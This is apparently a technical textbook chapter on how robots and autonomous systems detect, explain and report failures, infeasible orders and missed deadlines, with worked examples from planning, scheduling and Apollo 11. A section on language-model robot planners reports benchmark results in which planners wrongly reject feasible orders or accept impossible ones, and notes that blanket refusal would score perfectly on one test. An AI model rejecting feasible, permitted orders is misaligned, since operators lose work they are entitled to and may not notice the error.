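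The researchers showed 100 people online videos of a robot that failed to "prepare the product", once for each of these reasons. Each participant heard one of four styles of explanation. The weakest style named only the failed step: "I cannot prepare the product because I cannot weigh the product." Another gave the reason: "I cannot prepare the product because the scale is occupied." Two longer styles gave both. After each video, participants chose one of five remedies, such as clearing the scale or repairing the robot's vision sensors.

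People who heard no reason chose the right remedy significantly less often than people in each of the other groups. The three styles that included a reason didn't differ significantly, although with only 25 people per style the study could have missed a small difference. It is fairly clear that a report should give the reason for a failure, since "I cannot weigh the product" is true but doesn't show that the scale needs to be cleared.

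A robot can also show a failure by moving. Kwon, Huang and Dragan (2018), in *Expressing Robot Incapability*, studied arms that can't complete a movement, for instance because a cup is too heavy to lift. The gripper stays on the cup while the rest of the arm imitates the missing movement, so the elbow rises as if to lift. The robot finds a suitable motion *ξ*, a sequence of arm positions, by minimising

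*c*(*ξ*) + (1/*λ*) Σ ‖*ξₜ₊₁* − *ξₜ*‖²

while the gripper stays where it is and the arm avoids collisions. The second term favours smooth motion, and *λ* sets how much smoothness matters. The first term, *c*, is lower when the elbow, shoulder and base move in the direction the gripper should have moved. Each of them earns credit in proportion to

distance moved × (cos *θ*)³

where *θ* is the angle between its movement and the intended one. An elbow that rises 10 centimetres straight up earns 10 units of credit for the lifting task, while one that moves 25 centimetres at 45 degrees to the vertical earns only 8.8. The formula therefore favours a small, clear gesture over a large, ambiguous one.

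In the main study, 120 people watched videos of a simulated robot failing at one of five tasks. Half saw the robot make these gestures, and the rest saw it repeat its failed attempt. When they ranked the robot's possible goals, 95 per cent of those who saw the gestures put the correct one first, compared with 60 per cent of the others. The cause of the failure was harder to identify, and the gestures moved the correct one only from about third place to second on average. People also rated the gesturing robot as more trustworthy, but the study didn't test whether they would rely on it more when they shouldn't.

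The method covers only tasks in which the arm can't move an object as intended. It can't express a lost position or a fogged camera, and an operator in another building wouldn't see the gesture. Speech may be a better default when people are nearby. In *RFM-HRI* (2026), a study of medical robots that failed while retrieving items, 63.9 per cent of users preferred the robot to be open about the failure in words. This preference didn't vary significantly with the type of failure. Confusion decreased over repeated trials but frustration grew, so good explanations probably can't make up for repeated failures.

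### Too many alarms

A monitor that is accurate enough for one machine can overwhelm the staff who supervise a fleet. With 20 modules and a limit of three missed heartbeats, the driverless car in the earlier example had a false alarm about every 84 minutes. A control room for 100 such cars would receive one every 50 seconds. If each car had a real failure once in 1,000 hours, the room would receive about 700 false alarms for every real one. Because almost every alarm would be false, staff would be likely to dismiss the real ones too.

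The car and the control room can use different limits. Each car could slow down after three missed heartbeats and alert a person only after a fourth, which would reduce the control room's false alarms to about one every 84 minutes for the whole fleet. The car could also delay the alert until an automatic restart has failed.

Dependency graphs, severity levels and rules about what a vehicle is currently doing can further reduce the number of alarms. Each of these filters can also hide a real failure, so the system should record the alarms it withholds. The hospital robots could keep this record in their "black box", which has its own power supply and logs messages without interfering with the robot. Filtering doesn't help when every message is legitimate, as in the Waymo stoppage. The control room then needs one message that 60 cars are waiting at dark junctions, and a way to answer them together.

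### Forged and suppressed reports

An attacker who can send messages on the robots' network could forge a report that a healthy robot has lost its position, and the control system would take that robot out of service. An attacker could also hide a real failure by blocking messages.

A **message authentication code** protects against forgery. The sender and recipient share a secret key, which the sender uses to compute a short code from the content of each report. The recipient repeats the calculation and rejects the report if the codes differ. An attacker without the key can't produce a valid code, but could record a genuine report and send it again later. Each report therefore also needs a counter, included in the calculation of the code, so that the recipient can reject old reports.

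VDA 5050 messages contain a number that increases by one with each message of the same kind. If message 43 follows message 41, the recipient knows that message 42 is missing, whether because of an attack or a bad connection. If an attacker blocks every message from a certain point on, the recipient never sees a gap in the numbers and has to rely on a timeout. But if every robot stops when it loses contact, anyone who can jam the radio can stop the whole fleet. That may be acceptable in a warehouse, where a stopped robot is usually safe, but it is a serious weakness for cars in traffic.

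Authentication shows where a report came from but not whether it is true. A module that is broken or controlled by an attacker can send false reports with a valid code, so the recipient needs evidence that doesn't pass through that module. For the inspection robot, a fixed camera in the corridor could show whether the robot is where its localisation module places it.

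## How can a system tell that an order exceeds its capabilities?

A failure report describes what a robot has lost, but the system must then calculate which orders the robot can still carry out. The simplest test is whether any sequence of the robot's remaining capabilities leads from its current state to the goal.

### A search that proves there is no plan

Suppose the inspection robot is at its dock and has to photograph gauge 9, which is in a dark pump room behind a closed door. The planner describes the situation by the robot's place (dock, corridor or pump room) and by whether the door is open, the lamp is on and the photo exists. That makes 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 possible states. The robot has these capabilities:

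| Action | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Drive between dock and corridor | Nothing further |
| Open the door | Robot in the corridor, working arm |
| Drive between corridor and pump room | Open door |
| Switch the lamp on or off | Nothing further |
| Photograph gauge 9 | Robot in the pump room, lamp on |

A healthy robot can carry out the order in five actions. It drives to the corridor, opens the door, drives in, switches on the lamp and takes the photo.

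Now suppose the arm breaks at the dock. The planner lists every state the robot can reach in one action, then every new state it can reach from those, and so on. The door stays closed and the photo stays missing in all of these states, so the table shows only the place and the lamp.

| State examined | New states found |
|---|---|
| Dock, lamp off | Corridor, lamp off; dock, lamp on |
| Corridor, lamp off | Corridor, lamp on |
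| Dock, lamp on | None |
| Corridor, lamp on | None |

The search runs out of states to examine after four, and none of them includes a photo. This proves that no plan of any length leads to one.

### Achievable, unachievable or unknown

A planner that finds no plan has not always proved that there is none. If it considers only plans of up to four actions, it will find nothing for the healthy robot either, because the shortest plan has five. Real planners have limits on time and memory. Some also skip options that look unpromising, and many planners for robot arms try random positions, so they can miss a narrow gap between two pipes. A planner therefore needs three possible answers:

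- **Achievable**: it has found a plan, which another program can check action by action.
- **Unachievable**: it has a proof that no plan exists.
- **Unknown**: it stopped without a plan or a proof.

The operator needs to know whether the planner has proved the order unachievable or couldn't determine whether it is achievable. More computing time or a different planner may settle an undetermined case, but neither will help once the planner has proved that the order can't be achieved.

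Proving that no plan exists can take a long time, because each extra yes-or-no fact doubles the number of states. With 30 such facts there are about a billion states, which a planner examining a million a second would need 18 minutes to check. With 60 facts it would need more than 36,000 years. A planner can stop as soon as it finds one plan, but to prove that none exists it has to rule out every possible plan. Good planners save time by reasoning about whole groups of states. Even so, the general problem is PSPACE-complete, and no known method solves it quickly in every case.

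A planner can also supply a **certificate of unsolvability**, a proof that a separate program can check. One kind is a set of states with three properties:

1. It contains the present state.
2. It contains no state in which the robot has reached the goal.
3. No available action leads out of it.

For the robot with the broken arm, "door closed, robot outside the pump room, no photo" describes such a set. The checking program only has to go through the robot's actions. The robot can't open the door, can't drive through it while it is closed, and can't photograph the gauge from outside, and its other actions don't change any of these facts. The description would be just as short if the plant had a hundred more rooms. Finding a short description can be hard, but checking one is much easier. The check also protects the operator from a bug in the planner.

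### Explaining an impossible order to a person

Certificates are meant for programs, and a long one may not help an operator much. Sreedharan and colleagues (2019), in *Why Can't You Do That HAL?*, look for a shorter explanation by leaving details out of the planning problem. For example, a planner that ignores the condition of the ground lets a rover drive anywhere. Any plan that works in the full problem also works in one simplified this way, so if the simplified problem has no solution, the full problem has none either.

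Their example is a rover that must collect a rock sample and a soil sample. It reports that the task is impossible, and the operator asks why it doesn't collect the rock at point P4 and the soil at P7. The method then works as follows:

1. Start with simplified problems that have a solution, since the operator evidently thinks that there is one.
2. Add facts until no solution remains, keeping the amount of added information as small as possible. Here the added fact is which paths the rover can cross.
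3. Go back to a slightly simpler problem that has solutions, and list the *landmarks*, the subgoals that every solution must reach.
4. Find the first landmark that the rover can't reach once the added facts apply. Here it is being at P4.

The explanation is that the rover can't cross the rocky ground on the way to P4, so it can't reach the rock sample. The operator doesn't have to read about the rover's storage or soil equipment.

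Sreedharan and colleagues tested this style of explanation on paid online participants, who read a dialogue about delivering a package. One character asked why the package couldn't go by plane, and the other had to explain that the trucks lacked the fuel to reach the airport. In the first test, 94.8 per cent of 39 participants preferred a concise explanation to a list of three failed plans. In the second, about 75 per cent of 60 participants preferred an explanation that named the unreachable subgoal to one that showed only how a single plan failed. The study measured only preferences, not whether people understood the problem better or could correct the order.

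The method also takes time because it has to solve many planning problems. It averaged 8 seconds on problems about stacking blocks but 34 minutes on rover problems with limited energy. Its explanations needed about a third of the information in the full model for those rover problems, but 96 per cent for another set of problems.

### Orders that must hold whatever other people do

The search for gauge 9 relied on the assumption that nothing changes unless the robot acts. The robot can't use a fixed plan for an order such as "follow me", because it doesn't control where the person goes. It needs a controller with a suitable response to everything that may happen.

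**Reactive synthesis** is a way of computing such a controller. The input is a specification of the form

assumptions about the environment ⇒ requirements on the robot

Engineers usually write both sides in *linear temporal logic*, which adds symbols for time to ordinary logic. "Avoid the kitchen" becomes □¬kitchen, meaning that at every moment the robot is not in the kitchen. "Patrol the lounge" becomes □◇lounge, meaning that at every moment the robot still has a visit to the lounge to come. Kress-Gazit, Lahijanian and Raman describe synthesis as producing either a controller or a proof that the specification is infeasible.

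A specification can be infeasible in two ways. It is **unsatisfiable** if the robot must fail whatever the environment does, for example because it has to patrol two unconnected areas. It is **unrealisable** if some permitted behaviour of the environment can make the robot fail, for example if somebody can close the only door between the areas. The order to photograph gauge 7 was unrealisable because the door might swing shut.

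Raman, Lignos and colleagues (2013), in *Sorry Dave, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, built a system that accepts orders in ordinary English and explains the infeasible ones. An extended version appears in Lignos, Raman and colleagues, *Provably correct reactive control from natural language*, with examples about a robot assistant in a small hospital. One set of orders amounts to this:

1. Keep the camera off in restricted areas.
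2. Stay out of the lounge.
3. Begin in hall C.
4. Keep the camera on at all times.

Every room except the lounge, closet and kitchen counts as restricted. The system translates each sentence into logic, turning the first order into a separate rule for every restricted room. It records which sentence each rule came from, then tries to synthesise a controller and fails.

To find out why, it writes out what the rules require over the first few steps and has a general-purpose logic solver look for any sequence of positions and camera settings that satisfies them. The solver finds none. In one step from hall C, the robot can stay there or move to another hall or the lounge. The camera must be on by the end of that step, but the first order forbids having it on in the halls, and the second forbids entering the lounge.

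The solver returns a small group of rules that contradict each other, and the system traces these back to the original sentences. The explanation includes all four orders but only three of the many room rules, those for the three halls. It leaves out the patient rooms because they have nothing to do with the conflict. The user can also see possible remedies, such as starting the robot in the closet, where it could stay with its camera on.

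A **minimal core** is a group of rules that are infeasible together but become feasible if any one of them is dropped. When the solver can't find a core directly, the system uses a slower method that removes one rule at a time. Suppose the orders are "visit the kitchen", "don't go to the kitchen" and "always activate your camera". The visit is still impossible without the camera rule, so the system discards that rule. Removing the kitchen ban makes the visit possible, so the ban stays in the core. This method needs a new feasibility test for every rule and explains only one goal at a time, so a user who resolves one conflict may then discover another.

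Unrealisable orders are harder to explain, because the cause may be a long series of moves by somebody else. Lignos and colleagues therefore let the user play the robot's part in a simple game. If the orders are "follow me" and "avoid the kitchen", the program moves the person into the kitchen. When the user tries to follow, the program blocks the move and shows the order that forbids it. The user can then drop the second order or add the assumption that the person will never enter the kitchen.

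There is little evidence that explaining why an order is infeasible helps people. In a study with 14 participants, the system understood 94.1 per cent of 559 commands to a simulated search-and-rescue robot. That is a good result for language understanding, but the evidence for the explanations consists of worked examples. Later work such as *Resolving Ambiguity via Dialogue to Correct Unsynthesizable Controllers for Free-Flying Robots* (2023) examines how to repair the specification through conversation, so that the person doesn't need to know the formal language.

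### Where a vehicle can still go

Lignos and colleagues point out that their method doesn't explain failures caused by the way a vehicle moves. A rule can require a car to stop before a line, but whether the car can do so depends on its speed and brakes. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (Sifakis, 2026) includes acceleration and deceleration rates among the capabilities that decide whether a goal is feasible.

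A vehicle's **reachable set** at time *t* contains every state, such as a position and a speed, that it can reach at that time through some permitted combination of steering, braking and acceleration. If a goal lies outside the reachable set at every time, the vehicle can't achieve it.

For stopping in a straight line, the calculation is short. A car at speed *v* that takes a time *r* to react and then slows at a constant rate *a* travels

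*d* = *v* × *r* + *v*² / (2*a*)

A car travelling at 20 m/s, with a reaction time of half a second and braking at 8 m/s², needs 10 + 25 = 35 metres to stop. It can therefore obey an order to stop at a line 50 metres ahead. If the road is wet and the car can brake at only 4 m/s², it needs 10 + 50 = 60 metres and cannot obey the order.

An *inevitable collision state* is one from which every permitted control input leads to a collision. Suppose the car is on the dry road and a stopped truck blocks its lane 30 metres ahead. The car can't stop in that distance, but it may be able to swerve. Moving 2 metres sideways at an acceleration of 5 m/s² takes √(2 × 2 / 5), or about 0.9 seconds. Including the reaction time, the car travels about 28 metres before it is clear of the truck, so it can avoid a collision unless another car is in the next lane.

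A monitor has to act before the vehicle enters such a state. With the next lane occupied, the car must start reacting at least 35 metres from the truck. Moving obstacles are harder because the car has to assume where they will go. If it assumed that oncoming drivers might swerve into its path at any moment, it could hardly use a two-lane road.

Exact reachable sets are hard to compute for most vehicles, so engineers often use approximations. They can rule out a goal that lies outside an overestimate of the set, and confirm that the vehicle can reach one that lies inside an underestimate. Suppose the inspection robot's battery lasts for at most 800 metres in ideal conditions and at least 500 metres in the worst conditions it is expected to meet. A gauge 900 metres away in a straight line is out of reach, while one at the end of a clear 400-metre route is within reach. If the shortest route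 is 600 metres long, the robot can't tell whether it can reach the gauge until it has a better estimate of its energy consumption.

### When capabilities change during the task

Robots often lose capabilities after accepting an order. *A self-adaptation framework based on functional knowledge for augmented autonomy in robots* (Hernández, Bermejo-Alonso and Sanz, 2018) cites an estimate that ground robots at disaster sites run for an average of 6 to 20 hours between failures. If failures occur at a constant rate, a two-hour mission has a 10 to 28 per cent chance of at least one failure.

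After a failure, the robot has to repeat the test from its present state. If the arm breaks at the dock, the robot can't open the door to photograph gauge 9, but if the arm breaks just after opening the door, the robot can still finish because none of the remaining actions needs the arm. A certificate of unsolvability remains valid when the robot loses another capability, since fewer actions can't create a way out of the certificate's set of states. If a technician repairs the arm or somebody opens the door, the planner has to check the certificate again.

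This only works if the planner knows which actions a broken part affects. Hernández and colleagues observe that usually only the engineers have this knowledge. They put it into a model that the robot uses while running. The model links the mission to the functions it needs, and each function to the components that can provide it. For example, a robot might be able to localise itself with either a laser scanner or a camera. If the scanner fails, a supervising program can use the model to switch to the camera. If neither works, the planner should remove every action that depends on localisation. Hernández and colleagues demonstrated the approach on a real mobile robot, which recovered from a sensor failure. This shows that the approach is practical, but not how many kinds of failure it can handle.

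When a capability declines gradually, the robot needs to update a number instead of removing an action. If worn brakes reduce the car's deceleration from 8 to 5 m/s², its stopping distance grows from 35 to 50 metres. A car that still used the old figure would start braking 15 metres too late.

The same weakness affects every method in this section, because each one answers a question about a model of the robot and its surroundings.

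| Method | Error in the model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Search or certificate | It leaves out that a worker would open the door if asked | A valid proof that a feasible order is impossible |
| Explanation by abstraction | The map marks a clear path as blocked | A convincing explanation of an obstacle that isn't there |
| Reactive synthesis | It assumes that nobody will enter the kitchen | A controller that may fail when somebody does |
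| Reachable set | It uses dry-road braking on ice | A collision that seems avoidable until too late |

When a robot wrongly accepts an order, its success and failure conditions will probably detect the failed attempt. If it wrongly rejects an order, it never tries, so the mistake may go unnoticed for months. A rejection should therefore include the facts it depends on. An operator who reads "the door is closed and my arm is broken" can send someone to open the door.

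### Robot planners that use language models

Many recent robots use a language model or a vision-language model to turn orders into plans. The best models are now good at finding plans. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, 2025) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of 360 new planning tasks, compared with 234 for the strongest conventional planner. But a model that is good at finding plans can't necessarily prove that no plan exists.

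Early results on impossible tasks were poor. In *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), OpenAI's o1-preview correctly identified only 27 per cent of unsolvable block-stacking problems, and it sometimes called solvable ones unsolvable. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) gave models written descriptions of tasks and used a hidden formal model to determine whether a plan existed. The models recognised an unsolvable task in 32 of 360 attempts, or 8.9 per cent, and wrongly declared a solvable task impossible only once in 1,440 attempts. When they called a task impossible, they were therefore nearly always right, but their failure to do so was very weak evidence that the task was solvable. The models came from the GPT-4o and Gemini Flash families, which are older than the ones that did well in Corrêa's tests, so the newest models may do better.

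A robot must also relate the order to what its cameras show. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026) paired 1,250 images from robotics datasets with 6,069 instructions that a robot should not carry out as given. Some asked for something impossible, such as putting a keyboard inside a cup, and others were ambiguous or mentioned an object that wasn't there. The best of six models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, declined or asked for clarification in 39 per cent of cases. Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, which Google designed for robots, did so in 16.5 per cent. More reasoning effort made GPT-5.4 less likely to decline, perhaps because the model had more opportunity to invent a workaround. In 188 cases, GPT-5.4 planned to squeeze or lift an object to learn something the robot had no sensor for.

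Giving Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 a rule about when to decline, along with some examples, raised its refusal rate from 18.2 to 93.6 per cent on a sample of 1,000 instructions. But every instruction in the test was one to decline, so a robot that refused everything would score 100 per cent. The test also contains only 50 physically impossible instructions, and about two-thirds of it concerns missing objects, unclear wording or mistaken assumptions. The overall score is therefore a poor measure of whether a model can recognise orders that exceed a robot's physical limits.

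Other results suggest that models notice some kinds of impossibility more easily than others. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) reports that they detect a stated contradiction far better than missing information, and that several do badly when a tool they need is unavailable. *HELP* (2025) describes a planner for household robots whose feasibility check was right 77 per cent of the time. The check rejected "write Python code" but accepted folding the laundry, although the robot could only pick things up. The planner in *Hierarchical Prompting with Dual LLM Modules for Robotic Task and Motion Planning* (2026) recognised all three impossible tasks in its test, but a planner that recognises only 40 per cent of impossible tasks would do the same about once in 16 tries. Planners also sometimes reject feasible orders. Among the 12 worst results of one planner in *A Persian Vision-Language-Action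 Dataset and Benchmark for Ambiguity- and Infeasibility-Aware Instruction-to-Plan Grounding* (2026), there were two in which it rejected a feasible order and three in which it missed a physical obstacle.

A more promising approach is to have the model translate the order and a conventional planner determine whether it is feasible. *Grounded Vision-Language Interpreter for Long-Horizon Bimanual Task and Motion Planning* (2025) takes this approach for two-armed robots. A vision-language model turns the instruction and the camera's view into a formal planning problem. If the resulting plan requires a movement that the arms can't make, the system adds this as a constraint and formulates the problem again. An operator can inspect the formal problem for mistakes, which is much harder when the system gives only a refusal. But a motion planner that finds no movement may have run out of time. If the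 system then records the movement as impossible, the planner can wrongly conclude that a feasible order can't be carried out.

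## How can a system tell that it will run out of time?

A planner that finds a route to gauge 7 has shown only that the robot can get there eventually. The robot may still be late because a program doesn't finish its calculations before the motors need the result, or because the drive and the inspection take longer than the directive allows. The planner may also spend so long choosing a route that too little time remains to drive it. These problems need different checks, partly because computing deadlines are often milliseconds away and driving deadlines minutes away.

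### When a computation misses its deadline

Suppose one processor in the inspection robot runs three programs at fixed intervals. Each program has to finish before its next run is due, and it can interrupt any program below it in the table.

| Program | Computing time | Runs every | Share of processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 5 ms | 20 ms | 25% |
| Perception | 15 ms | 50 ms | 30% |
| Planning | 30 ms | 100 ms | 30% |

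The processor is busy 85 per cent of the time, but spare capacity doesn't prove that every program meets its deadline. Audsley, Burns and colleagues (1993), in *Applying New Scheduling Theory to Static Priority Pre-emptive Scheduling*, point out that two programs whose deadlines equal their computing times can never both be guaranteed to finish on time, however little of the processor they use. If both start together, one has to wait for the other and misses its deadline.

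**Response-time analysis** finds the longest time *R* that a program can take from the moment it is ready to run until it finishes:

*R* = *C* + Σ ⌈*R* / *Tⱼ*⌉ × *Cⱼ*

Here *C* is the program's own computing time. The sum covers every program that can interrupt it, each with computing time *Cⱼ* and interval *Tⱼ*, and the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number of runs. (The full formula also includes time spent waiting for data that a lower-priority program has locked.) *R* appears on both sides because a program that takes longer leaves room for more interruptions. The solution is to start with a low estimate and repeat the calculation until the answer stops changing. For planning, this goes as follows:

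1. In 30 ms, control can run twice and perception once, so the total is 30 + 10 + 15 = 55 ms.
2. In 55 ms, control can run three times and perception twice, so the total is 30 + 15 + 30 = 75 ms.
3. In 75 ms, control can run four times and perception twice, so the total is 30 + 20 + 30 = 80 ms.
4. In 80 ms, the programs run no more often than that, so the answer stays at 80 ms.

Planning therefore always finishes at least 20 ms before its deadline. Suppose perception slows to 25 ms because the camera's view is full of objects. In 100 ms, control then needs 25 ms, perception 50 ms and planning 30 ms. The total is 105 ms, so planning can miss its deadline. Perception still finishes within 35 ms, before its deadline of 50 ms. A monitor that checked only for missed deadlines would report the planner, although the planner's code and workload haven't changed.

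Irregular data can use up the spare time too. If perception starts when a camera image arrives, and a late image is followed by one that is on time, two runs of perception start closer together. Audsley and colleagues allow for this by replacing *R* / *Tⱼ* with (*R* + *Jⱼ*) / *Tⱼ*, where *Jⱼ* is the longest delay. With perception back at 15 ms, delays of up to 20 ms leave planning's longest response time at 80 ms. But if images can be 25 ms late, perception can run three times during one run of planning instead of twice, and planning's longest response time rises to 100 ms.

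A running system can detect such problems by measuring two times for each program. The elapsed time shows whether the program met its deadline. The processor time, which leaves out interruptions, shows whether the program itself has slowed down. A monitor can also put the measured processor times into the formula to predict a missed deadline. In the example, planning meets its deadline as long as perception needs no more than 22.5 ms and images arrive on time, so the monitor could give a warning at 20 ms. The prediction can still be wrong, because the slowest of the last thousand runs may be faster than the slowest possible run.

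The aircraft software built by Dubey and colleagues checks every process for missed deadlines, including the processes that manage failures. These checks run in parallel with the process, so they still work if it gets stuck. Missing a "soft" deadline produces a warning. If a process misses a "hard" deadline, the framework stops it and reports the violation to the component's local manager, which in their example restarts the process. Restarting can help if the process was stuck, but it is less useful if the processor has too much work, because the process may soon miss another deadline.

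### Apollo 11's overload alarms

On 20 July 1969, the guidance computer of Apollo 11's lunar lander ran short of processing time while Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin were descending to the Moon. It raised five alarms, four with code 1202 and one with code 1201. *Exegesis of the 1201 and 1202 Alarms* (1969), a letter from the MIT Instrumentation Laboratory group that wrote the software, explained them about two weeks later.

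Every two seconds, the computer started a long job called SERVICER, which updated the lander's position, calculated how to steer and set the engine's thrust. NASA's mission report says that the computer normally ran at about 90 per cent of its capacity during the busiest part of the descent. But a radar that the landing didn't need was sending it meaningless pulses, because two electrical signals were out of step. There were up to 12,800 pulses a second, and each took 11.72 microseconds to process:

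12,800 × 0.00001172 s = 0.15 s

The pulses could therefore take up 15 per cent of the computer's time, bringing the total load to about 105 per cent, the same overload as in the robot with slow perception. *Tales from the Lunar Module Guidance Computer* (Eyles, 2004) puts the loss at about 13 per cent. Eyles had programmed the landing software, and he and his colleagues had tried to leave some spare time for a loss they couldn't foresee. The laboratory's letter gives their target as about 10 per cent.

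SERVICER could no longer finish within two seconds, but the clock started a new copy anyway. Each unfinished copy kept the memory it was using. The computer had eight small memory areas, one for each job, and five larger ones for jobs that did vector calculations. When a job needed an area and none was free, the computer raised an alarm, with code 1202 for the small areas and 1201 for the large ones. The computer thus detected the overload indirectly, by running out of memory for new jobs.

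After each alarm, the computer restarted its software. It cleared all the waiting jobs, then resumed only those the programmers had marked as essential, each from a recently saved point. It kept only the newest copy of SERVICER. Displays the astronauts had called up disappeared until they asked for them again.

The MIT Instrumentation Laboratory had a good reason not to have the computer drop the job with the lowest priority. Priority determined which job ran first, and a crucial job could have a low priority. SERVICER was crucial, but according to Eyles it had the lowest priority of the landing jobs because it took so long. The programmers instead decided in advance what to restart, although according to the letter they might have forgotten something important.

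The restarts worked better early in the descent than later. The first two alarms came while Aldrin was using an extra display, and he noticed that the two seemed linked. The restarts removed the display, which reduced the load enough to end the problem. The other three alarms came within about 40 seconds of each other, after the computer had begun extra calculations that let the crew change the landing site. By then, the essential jobs alone overloaded it. Each restart cleared the backlog, but a new one built up until Armstrong switched to a partly manual mode that needed less computation.

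NASA found that guidance and control were unaffected. *Simulating the RR-CDU Interface* (Tillman, 1969) describes a simulation at Grumman, the company that built the lander, in which the same flight program raised seven alarms but the landing still seemed normal to the pilot. This is good evidence that the software could cope with an overload of this size, but Tillman wrote that the largest overload it could handle was "hard to say". Armstrong later said that the alarms had kept the crew's attention inside the cockpit, so they couldn't study the landing site.

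The evidence from 1969 favours unfinished copies of SERVICER as the cause of the alarms. In Tillman's simulation, the job requesting memory at each of the seven alarms was a landing job. Adler (1998), who also worked on the software, recalls differently in *Apollo 11 Program Alarms* that the computer kept scheduling jobs to process radar data until it ran out of memory.

In November 1968, the laboratory had proposed a different design, in which each cycle of SERVICER would start only when the previous one had finished. An overload would then have lengthened the cycles instead of filling the memory. The proposal was not approved in January 1969. Its disadvantage was that it is harder to verify that steering stays stable when the time between corrections varies. For the next flight, the programmers made the computer block the useless pulses. Some people had known about the radar connection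 before the flight, and many had known what a 15 per cent loss would do to the landing program, but according to the letter they "never got together on the subject".

### When the task itself takes too long

Even with a fast enough computer, the robot may be unable to drive somewhere and back in time. The system can check this with a **simple temporal network**, which represents a task as a set of events and limits on the time between them. *Temporal constraint networks* (Dechter, Meiri and Pearl, 1991) developed the general framework for reasoning about such limits.

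Suppose the robot needs at least 8 minutes to reach a gauge, 5 to inspect it and 8 to drive back, and the operator wants it back within 20 minutes. Let *S* be the time it starts, *A* the time it arrives, *F* the time it finishes the inspection and *R* the time it returns. Every requirement can be written as "one time minus another is at most this number".

| Requirement | Constraint |
|---|---|
| At least 8 minutes to the gauge | *S* − *A* ≤ −8 |
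| At least 5 minutes for the inspection | *A* − *F* ≤ −5 |
| At least 8 minutes back | *F* − *R* ≤ −8 |
| Back within 20 minutes | *R* − *S* ≤ 20 |

Adding the four constraints cancels every term on the left and leaves −1 on the right. The result, 0 ≤ −1, is impossible, so no schedule can meet all four requirements.

In the network, each event is a point and each constraint is an arrow between two points, with the number as its length. The four arrows for this trip form a **negative cycle**, a loop whose total length is below zero (here, −1). A workable schedule exists if and only if the network has no negative cycle, and standard shortest-path algorithms can check this quickly. The operator could check this trip by adding 8, 5 and 8, but the network is more useful when several robots share a charger and a lift, because a contradiction may then involve dozens of constraints. The cycle also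 shows how to fix the problem, which here means giving the robot one more minute or saving a minute on one of the drives or the inspection.

If the operator extends the deadline to 25 minutes, the network gives the latest acceptable time for each event. The robot has to finish the inspection by minute 17 to get back in time, so it has to reach the gauge by minute 12. If it has not arrived by then, it can report about 13 minutes before the deadline that it will be late. A timer set to 25 minutes would raise an alarm only after the robot had failed.

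### Durations that the robot can't choose

A simple temporal network treats every duration as if the robot could choose it. Suppose a trip has two drives with 5 minutes between them, and each drive takes 8 to 12 minutes, depending on how many people are in the corridor. With a deadline of 25 minutes, the network contains a workable schedule, because the trip takes 21 minutes if both drives are fast. But the robot can't control how crowded the corridor is, and the trip takes 29 minutes if both drives are slow.

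*The Dynamic Controllability of Conditional STNs with Uncertainty* (Hunsberger, Posenato and Combi, 2012) describes networks that contain such uncontrollable durations. A network is **dynamically controllable** if the robot can meet every constraint whatever the uncertain durations turn out to be, deciding each step only from what has happened so far. An algorithm checks this by looking for constraints that would force an uncertain duration into a narrower range than it has, which *Security Constraints in Temporal Role-Based Access-Controlled Workflows (Extended Version)* (2015) calls "squeezing". After a 12-minute drive and a 5-minute inspection, the 25-minute deadline leaves only 8 minutes for a drive that may take 12, so the trip is not dynamically controllable.

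A robot may need to use "what has happened so far" to decide when to act. Suppose it has to begin its inspection within two minutes of arriving, before its camera overheats. No start time fixed in advance will work for every drive, because a slow drive could require starting at minute 12 or later, and a fast one at minute 10 or earlier. But a robot that starts when it arrives will always succeed.

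Other directives require information the robot doesn't have yet. Suppose it has to alert a technician between two and four minutes before it gets back to the dock. If the drive back takes 8 minutes, it should send the message 4 to 6 minutes after leaving the gauge. If the drive takes 12, it should send it after 8 to 10. Six minutes into the drive, the robot has to decide whether to send the message without knowing how long the rest will take. An extra observation can solve this. If the stretch from a certain door to the dock always takes two to four minutes, the robot can send the message as it passes the door.

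For networks like these, the time needed to check dynamic controllability grows only polynomially with their size. The check becomes much harder if the network also contains alternatives, such as visiting two gauges in either order, or conditions, such as taking a second photo if the reading is high. *Complexity Bounds for the Controllability of Temporal Networks* (2019) proves that the check is then PSPACE-complete, like the general planning problem.

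Dynamic controllability is also a strict standard because it requires success in every possible case. With a deadline of 28 minutes, the robot would fail the check because the trip can take 29. But if each drive is equally likely to take any time between 8 and 12 minutes, and the two drives are independent, the robot would be late on only about 3 per cent of trips. Many operators would accept that risk for a routine inspection. A report should therefore distinguish "I may be late" from "I will be late", and give the probability if the robot has enough data to estimate it.

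### When planning uses up the time

Planning takes time too. The planner that needed 18 minutes to check a billion states might not prove a 15-minute directive impossible until three minutes after the deadline. It needs its own time limit and, ideally, should have a usable answer when it reaches that limit.

An **anytime algorithm** finds a rough answer quickly and keeps improving it, so the system can stop it at any time and use the best answer so far. For a route planner, the results might look like this.

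| Planning time | Driving time on best route so far | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 400 s | 401 s |
| 5 s | 340 s | 345 s |
| 10 s | 325 s | 335 s |
| 30 s | 315 s | 345 s |
| 60 s | 312 s | 372 s |

Of these options, the robot would arrive soonest by planning for 10 seconds. Going from 5 to 10 seconds of planning saves 15 seconds of driving, but the next 20 seconds of planning save only 10. If the aim is to arrive early, more planning is worthwhile only while each extra second is likely to save more than a second of driving.

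The robot doesn't have this table when it starts planning. Developers can measure how quickly the planner's answers usually improve and give the robot the averages, but these may be wrong for an unusual building. If all the good routes begin along the same corridor, the robot can avoid the choice by starting to drive while the planner works on the rest. Early answers also have to be safe. A rough route may be longer than necessary, but it mustn't go through the flooded bay.

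How much planning time is reasonable also depends on the surroundings. Gat sets no fixed limit on how long the sequencer's computations may take, because this depends on how quickly the environment changes and which behaviours the robot has. In ATLANTIS, Gat's own version of the three-layer architecture, the sequencer also controls the planner, so a layer that does no long searches itself can cut the planner's search short.

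### The latest moment for a safe abort

The **latest safe abort time** is the last moment at which a system can start to abandon its task and still be sure of reaching safety:

latest safe abort time = time of the danger − longest time needed to reach safety

Suppose the inspection robot is at a gauge in a tunnel that will flood at minute 30, and the drive out takes up to 12 minutes. The robot has to leave by minute 18. If an operator has to approve the abort and may take 3 minutes to answer, the warning has to reach the operator by minute 15.

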